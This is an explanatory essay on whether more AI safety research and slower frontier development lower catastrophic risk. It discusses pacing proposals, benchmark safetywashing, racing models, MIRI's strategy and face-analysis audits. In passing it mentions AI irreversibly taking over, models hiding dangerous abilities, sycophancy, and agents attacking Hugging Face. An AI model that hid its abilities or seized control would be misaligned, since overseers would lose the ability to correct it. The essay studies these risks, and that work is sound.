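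Regulators would have trouble telling the two kinds of research apart, since most projects are probably a mixture and companies know much more about them than regulators do. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing they devote to safety. A company that used this computing to improve its products would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5% of computing power and raising the share if it works.

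Companies could do more safety research without slowing AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from capability research. In the model, doing this early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on how dangerous full-speed progress is assumed to be. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This challenges the assumption that safety research lacks time more than anything else. But the remaining risk is enormous in both cases, and the results depend on how quickly extra computing power turns into knowledge that makes AI safer, which nobody has measured well.

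The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why research and slowing down depend on each other. He divides what a society needs into safety progress (learning how to build AI safely), risk evaluation (knowing how dangerous the next step is), and capability restraint (being able to hold back when it is too dangerous). At each stage, people need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. AI systems can do much of the alignment research, which Carlsmith thinks will help a lot, but that work also takes time.

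But Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to give up technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively. He also wants people to develop the ability to slow AI development before they know whether they will need it. Risk evaluation can then help them decide when to use it. He concedes that slowing down may be the worse choice, even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remains, if the available ways of doing it cause enough harm.

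### How fast the models are improving

How much time researchers already have depends on how fast AI is improving. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

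Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

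If the estimated speedup of about twofold is right, safety researchers now have roughly half as long between capability levels, unless AI has sped up their own work too. The estimate may not apply to messier work, where success is harder to define. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

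Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable excuse, but it means the public must trust METR on the point that matters most for deciding how urgently to act.

The assessment also exposed a weakness in how Anthropic judges its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that is late to notice it has crossed such a threshold will also be late to slow down.

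### Six weeks, 14 days or many years

Amodei's September plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that somebody can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

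Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It had begun working with embedded evaluators by 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported on progress.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Other research continued. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and a government agency could lengthen it.

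The AI Futures Project assessed the effects the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland welcomed the measures but estimated that they would add little time. The table gives the median estimates, with an earlier one from Larsen and Dean in the last row.

| Measure | What it would delay | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
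| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

As a simplified example, suppose each new model makes AI research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. If researchers have to wait 14 days to use a new model, they carry on with the previous one and do two-thirds of the work they could have done, so the wait delays their research by almost five days. Over six generations of models, the delay adds up to 28 days. With a 60-day wait, the total would be 120 days, as long as each generation takes more than 60 days to build.

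The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed but gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran it separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a wait of nearly six months would provide the first of Amodei's extra years.

The result depends heavily on how much each model speeds up research. If each one made research only 5% faster, six 14-day waits would delay research by just four days in total. A waiting period therefore causes little delay if rapid self-improvement isn't happening, and the AI Futures Project hopes this will make the waiting period acceptable to sceptics.

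All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are the medians of wide distributions, and those for the 60–90 day wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Nobody has seen fully automated AI research, so that part of the model can't be checked against experience. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A mistake about that date would affect both the forecasts with a waiting period and those without one, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either date. But a mistake about how quickly AI improves after that would change the difference too.

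The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim and the model's estimate may both be right, since a company can release a product six weeks late and lose only a few days of research. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from what Anthropic does with those weeks. If the AI model it trains in January is better aligned and harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely postpones superintelligence.

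Häggström was much less polite. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After the second essay, he changed the reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI does much of the safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes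 people can build it safely.

Nobody knows who is right about the time, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If AI systems soon become good and trustworthy alignment researchers, a year of their work could achieve as much as many years of today's research. If they don't, Amodei's extra year or two could pass with the problem still unsolved. The measures he has announced so far, though, would add only about a month.

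### Objections to slowing down

Amodei's complaint about 2023 applies to any slowdown that comes too early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that an early pause would hold AI at a stage where safety work achieves relatively little, and would stop people from learning when the critical period is. It recommends measures that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, when the risk of going too fast is higher and more capable systems can help with alignment and governance.

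This is a good argument against halting everything at an arbitrary date, but a weaker one against pacing. Researchers could still study current models while the next generation is slowed, and they have hardly exhausted the "gold mine" that Amodei discovered this year. A government that plans to slow development later may also change its mind, or miss the moment without noticing. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but they all want to start with a moderate version to gain practice.

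Another objection is that if chips and better methods accumulate while a government restricts training, companies could make a sudden jump once the restriction ends. If the computing power available for the largest training run grew fourfold each year, ending a two-year freeze would allow a sixteenfold increase at once, and researchers would not have studied the models in between.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the policy ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Lifting a limit gradually avoids a sudden end. Whether progress could catch up is harder to judge, partly because companies that could not train larger models might buy fewer chips. The AI Futures Project takes the danger seriously for long international agreements, where unused computing power would be "dry tinder" if the agreement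 collapsed. The danger is smaller for a domestic slowdown, which could not last as long.

The objection that rivals will continue is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which becomes more valuable as AI itself does more of the research. These are good reasons to think that the United States could slow down for several months, perhaps a year, without losing its lead. They do little to justify the many years that Lifland wants, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

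Carlsmith shows that racing need not be each country's best choice whatever the other does, so such an agreement isn't necessarily hopeless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. But if both countries go slowly, the risk falls to 10%, and starting a race would raise it to 50%. Each would then prefer to go slowly as long as the other did. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway. Even so, the example suggests that persuading governments of the risk is more useful than it would be if they were certain to race regardless.

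Finally, the companies asking for time make money from the race. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest ever initial public offering less than two weeks before it announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether the delay was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick.

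In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control and only then use its lead to work on alignment, by which time the lead may be less than a month. Amodei says leading the field helps Anthropic pull competitors towards safer practices, though he admits it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could have much of that influence from second place.

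A financial interest is a good reason not to take a company's word, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. Häggström and Lifland don't run AI companies, and both want development to go more slowly than Amodei does. Suspicion of a company's motives is a better argument for outside checks than against slowing down. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's reports are of limited value because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) seized on this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Embedded evaluators are a partial remedy, unless the company redacts their findings.

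### Time for social study and public debate

Amodei also wants time for the public to discuss how society should use AI. Ball complained that Amodei never said who he would explain his models to once he understood them. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's plan is much more specific about evaluators than about anybody else.

Social research may need the extra time even more than technical research. AI can help researchers run alignment experiments faster, but finding out how three years of AI tutoring affect a child still takes three years. It also takes time to learn what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI, and how their towns recover. Gans argued that people discover many harms only by using a technology. Pacing would still allow this, because existing models could keep spreading while companies held back new ones. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies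 to use about 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Under a long waiting period, the public could have a new model before the company's researchers were allowed to use it to build its successor, so outsiders would have a chance to notice problems first.

Voters and legislators would also have to decide who controls a slowdown. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder under a simple limit on computing power.

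A country would also have to decide how much risk to accept. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and each of three companies is allowed to run a risk of roughly 1% a month. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Researchers can try to estimate such risks, but they have no special authority to accept them for everyone else. A 14-day wait is long enough to run some tests on a new model, but too short for a country to debate how much risk to accept.

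## Why might more research fail to lower the risk?

Extra time for research makes people safer only if the findings change the systems that companies build. If a researcher finds a way to tell when a model is hiding a dangerous ability, the method has to work on the systems people use as well as on the small model in the experiment. A developer then has to adopt it, and keep it when a competitor releases a faster product without it. All of this has to happen before the dangerous system arrives.

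If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, about a third of findings get through all five. That is wasteful, but research would still be useful, because doubling the number of findings would double the number that get through. To show that more research won't lower the risk, a critic has to argue that one of the steps almost never succeeds or that some research does damage along the way, and critics have argued both. Extra research mainly helps with the first two steps, while the rest depend largely on companies and governments.

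### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, an effect called capability spillover. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly.

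Paul Christiano started working full-time on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017, because he thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people judging what it did. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human judgments from the start instead of simulated ones. This alignment research later helped OpenAI create ChatGPT, which it trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer app on record at the time.

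Christiano defended the work that month in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems, and that more ambitious alignment methods need the same ingredients as RLHF. He also argued that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work on it and on early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

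One critic in the comments doubted this, arguing that ChatGPT had just done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. As evidence, the critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved too badly to be a viable product. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT mostly showed how good language models had already become.

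Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted this figure, and estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

Suppose safety progress is the speed of safety research multiplied by the time available. Research that raises the speed by 10% still helps if it shortens the time by less than 9.1%, because 1.1 × 0.909 ≈ 1. If five years remain, 9.1% is about five and a half months. Losing four weeks of those five years would be worthwhile if RLHF made all later safety research 1.6% faster.

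The critic also guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up dangerous AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. But even five times Christiano's highest estimate is 20 weeks, still less than five and a half months.

However, nobody has measured how much RLHF sped up safety research, so the 10% is only an assumption. Small losses also add up, since ten projects that each lose four weeks would lose about nine months in total. Together, they would have to make safety research 18% faster to compensate. Legislators and people who study AI in schools would lose those months too, and they gain little from a better way to train chatbots.

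Spillover may not even be harmful. Someone who appears to be the philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leans towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good. In his view, it would start the intelligence explosion earlier but make it slower, because companies would have fewer chips, and society would start paying attention sooner. He admits that he keeps changing his mind. With the direction of the effect this uncertain, spillover gives researchers little reason to give up alignment research, but good reason to choose projects carefully. Christiano, too, warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

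### Measuring the wrong thing

Researchers may also believe they have made AI safer when they have only made it more capable. Presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety is called safetywashing, and it can be unintentional. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

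They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

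| What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people have written | −31.4% |
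| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model. On others, including those for sycophancy and weapons knowledge, bigger models did worse.

One example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time, but its stated confidence is always 100%. It has a much better score, 0.10, even though it is overconfident. Across chat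 models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. With a measure that isolates calibration, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capability work gets mistaken for safety work. People tend to count whatever safety teams publish as safety research. Companies like to report good safety scores, particularly when regulators are paying attention. Researchers who want grants also have a reason to describe their capability work as safety work.

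A high correlation can also be good news. If models learn to avoid misconceptions as they grow, safety researchers can work on other problems, as Ren and colleagues recommend. But a model that improves on such a test isn't necessarily safer overall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is far more coherent than GPT-2 but could help somebody design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

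Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, the abstract reasoning behind much of this work, is counterproductive. They tested benchmarks, and a poor benchmark for an idea doesn't show the idea is wrong.

Later work suggests the problem has become more complicated. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of their analysis. Scores on tests of ethics and bias often correlated more closely with capability than with each other, while more capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal were an exception, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measured something different from capability.

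BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy scores tracked tests of reasoning more closely than other tests of bias. A company can therefore report less bias when its model has mainly become better at reading comprehension.

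Tests of agents have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models. It would score only 0.5 if recognising safe and unsafe records counted equally. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models at avoiding harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, so a company could truthfully call it the safest or the least safe of the group, depending on which result it cited.

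Wang and colleagues also show how easily small studies can mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between these two abilities, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They tested only models from 2024 and 2025, so their rankings are already out of date, but testing newer models wouldn't fix a scoring rule that rewards a program for always giving the same answer.

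Other researchers found all of these problems, and most can be fixed. They weaken the claim that more study lowers risk only when nobody checks the tests, or when companies keep using tests after flaws are found. Ren and colleagues found some evidence that companies do this. One version of BBQ includes enough information to answer each question. It was meant as a comparison, not a test of bias, but Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

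### False reassurance and racing

A safety study can be worse than no study if the company overestimates how well it works. In the earlier example, a system with a 15% chance of being harmful was worth releasing only after a study that caught 80% of harmful systems. If the study catches only 10% but the company believes it catches 80%, the company will wait a year, release whatever passes, and expect to gain. The true expected value of this plan is −5.85. Without the study, the company would have kept the system off the market and lost nothing.

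Accurate information can also increase danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everybody.

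Teams also differ in enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, which measures how much ability varies. Winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times e, the level of enmity between teams. But reducing safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make disaster more likely, while greater variation in ability makes it less likely because a team gains less by reducing safety.

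The calculation changes when teams know more. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to give up some safety to stay ahead. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
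| Two milder rivals with similar abilities (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger is lowest in all three cases when teams don't know even their own abilities. But once they do, sharing that knowledge can help, as it does in the last row. Going from two bitter rivals to five also adds more danger than most of the changes in information, which suggests that merging teams would do more good than keeping secrets.

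The model is a weak argument against safety research, because "information" in it means knowledge of how capable each team is, not how to build AI safely. Research that made precautions easier to take would leave teams less to gain by skipping them, which lowers the risk in the model. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are, but real companies may be far too optimistic, and research could correct that.

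One commenter on *AI Arms Race* objected that an AI might have to be fairly safe to be useful at all, and another wanted to add a government regulator. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's three authors, also helped write the 2016 research on interrupting AI systems, so he evidently didn't conclude that safety research was futile.

The model does apply to research on capabilities, including some meant to improve safety. Evaluators who publish how quickly a company's models are improving tell the public how urgent the danger is, but they also tell the company's rivals how far behind they are. METR's assessment of Anthropic had both effects. This may be a reason to give some findings to regulators first, but the public is unlikely to demand an end to a race it learns nothing about.

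### Too little time

Even excellent research is no use if it arrives too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. He decided that he had been completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI was one of the first organisations to work on what people now call alignment. It later changed its whole strategy because it expected this research to arrive too late.

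In 2017 MIRI began a large new programme of technical research. Three years later Nate Soares, its director at the time, wrote that the effort had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the post's opening, where Yudkowsky calls it obvious that humanity won't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

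In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, formally announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it thought most alignment research avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Politicians and the public had also responded to warnings more sensibly than it expected. For example, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan was even less likely to.

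A few months later, MIRI stated its aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its budget has changed to match. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) projected spending $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, including most of its governance work. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. MIRI has thus partly replaced alignment research with governance research, because a shutdown would require a way for governments to check that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model.

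One staff member disagreed in the announcement itself. They thought that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term, and that empirical evidence would persuade regulators and laboratories more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would put people off technical research.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everybody will die. They compare researchers who are optimistic about alignment to alchemists with grand theories about turning lead into gold. Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because nobody would survive a superintelligence that turned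 out badly.

Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, replies that this argument assumes a sudden jump. If AI improves gradually, each generation will resemble the one before, and researchers will have many chances to learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Most people who work on the problem expect enough continuity for today's research to be useful, which is "why they bother". Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden jump. A reader commenting on *More Was Possible* pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their book's online supplement that thresholds matter little to the argument.

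Collier makes the stronger case about research, though perhaps not about danger. If AI develops gradually, studying the second-to-last model would probably teach people something about the last one. But a gradual process could still end with an AI that nobody can control.

Events since then have given each side some support. When agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers saw a serious failure that everybody survived. But AI is improving faster than it was, and Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet to align superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, says safety work has solved none of the central problems.

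How much faster research would help depends heavily on how certain people are about the difficulty of alignment. If five years remain and alignment needs 50 years of research at today's speed, making research 10% faster won't help, because it yields only five and a half years' worth. But if alignment could need anything from 0 to 50 years of work, with every length equally likely, the chance of finishing in time is 10%, and research that is 10% faster raises it to 11%. One percentage point matters a great deal if the alternative is extinction. Five extra years would raise the chance to 20%, though, so MIRI could be wrong to call technical research nearly hopeless and still be right that a long delay is worth more.

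### Who decides, and who pays

Some critics think the central problem is who controls AI, which no experiment can settle. In their view, even a complete solution to alignment would only give the owners of AI a more obedient tool. Similarly, an audit might show that software for monitoring warehouse workers treats men and women equally, but it would not settle whether the employer should be watching them all day.

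Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, fears that campaigners against harmful AI will end up administering audits and reports while companies go on collecting data and weakening workers. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, compares this to what happened in the United States after the Second World War. The Truman administration promoted racial equality partly as a right to safety from "lawless violence", which the political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues made lawful violence seem legitimate. Reformers concentrated on modernising police procedures, and American prisons went on to grow enormously.

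This could happen, but the comparison doesn't show that it is likely. Audits can also give campaigners the evidence they need, as Latanya Sweeney's search for names did. A fairer distribution of power wouldn't be enough to make AI safe, because a system can be democratically owned without anyone knowing how to control it. Chen accepts that people in companies, universities and government are making AI safer. His argument is strongest against politicians who treat a technical standard as a substitute for deciding what AI should be used for.

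Money may affect which questions researchers ask. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla counted professors' ties to large technology companies and compared the companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. They argued that a company can influence a field by supporting researchers whose questions suit it and improving its own reputation, without asking anybody to falsify a result.

Companies now control the equipment for AI research and much of the talent. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Academics often need a company's permission to examine the inner workings of the best models.

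Industry money doesn't prevent all criticism. Desai and colleagues showed that companies rely on a misleading test of bias, even though three of the researchers work at Microsoft and another has received support from OpenAI and Google. But they were studying how to measure AI better, and companies can use the answer. A company has much less reason to pay for research on whether it should be allowed to build a product, or whether it has too much power. If funding discourages such research, the effect will be hard to detect, because nobody can count the studies researchers chose not to propose. Public funding would make those questions easier to study, though researchers would still have to negotiate with the companies that own the largest models to examine them.

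## What has study changed so far?

Some effects of research are easier to detect, because researchers have sometimes tested a product both before and after publishing a study of its faults. Those tests are the most direct evidence on whether research lowers risk, although "lowers risk" can mean three different things:

- A harmful behaviour becomes rarer in tests.
- A company changes its practice, for example by repairing a product or withdrawing it.
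- People outside the company suffer less harm.

Better test results don't guarantee less harm. Total harm depends on how often a system fails, how often people use it and how much damage each failure does. If a company halves its software's error rate but people use it three times as much, the number of errors rises by half.

### Face analysis

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who later helped write "Stochastic Parrots", tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In some standard collections of test photographs, only about 5% of the people had darker skin, so a program could misclassify many of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament. The programs made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but misclassified between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned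 women.

Buolamwini and Gebru published this audit, "Gender Shades", in February 2018 and named the three companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August with two more companies and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of darker-skinned women that each program misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
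| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All five companies could have read about the problem in February. The three that Buolamwini and Gebru had named improved greatly by August, while Amazon was still nearly as bad as IBM and Face++ had been in 2017. This suggests that being named publicly mattered more than the finding itself.

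The comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and they may have improved too. The named companies also had advance notice, because Buolamwini and Gebru sent them the paper in December 2017, with the company names removed, and told them when it would become public. IBM released a new version 66 days later, two weeks after an article in the New York Times. It probably started work before the article appeared, but it knew that publicity was coming.

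Amazon's case was close to a second experiment, and it showed the same pattern. Raji and Buolamwini named the company in 2019, and *Saving Face* (2020), a further audit, found a gap of only half a percentage point between Amazon's best and worst results for different groups on this task. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19 points. The new audit used different photographs, so it doesn't show exactly how much Amazon improved.

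Publicity could hardly have achieved this without measurements showing the companies which faces their software got wrong. Having outsiders do the measuring also helped. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5% of darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate that Raji and Buolamwini found, but IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* found large gaps on tasks that nobody had publicly audited. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on deciding whether two photographs show the same person, a more dangerous task because a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The repairs also created a new problem, because IBM gathered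 a more varied set of faces from the photo site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured.

Companies later did more than correct errors. During the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners had cited the Gender Shades audit in letters to companies and regulators, so it probably helped, but the protests seem to have determined the timing. After IBM's exit, Consumer Reports noted that facial recognition was still a thriving business.

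Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that guesses a person's gender, age or emotional state (Hill, 2022, *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*). It kept the technology in tools for people with disabilities, such as an app that describes objects to people with impaired vision (Fortune, 2022). Microsoft withdrew the feature even though it had almost eliminated the errors that Gender Shades found. Activists and academics had argued for years that companies shouldn't sell such software because it could be invasive as well as biased, and making it more accurate doesn't address the concern about invasiveness.

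### Choosing patients for extra care

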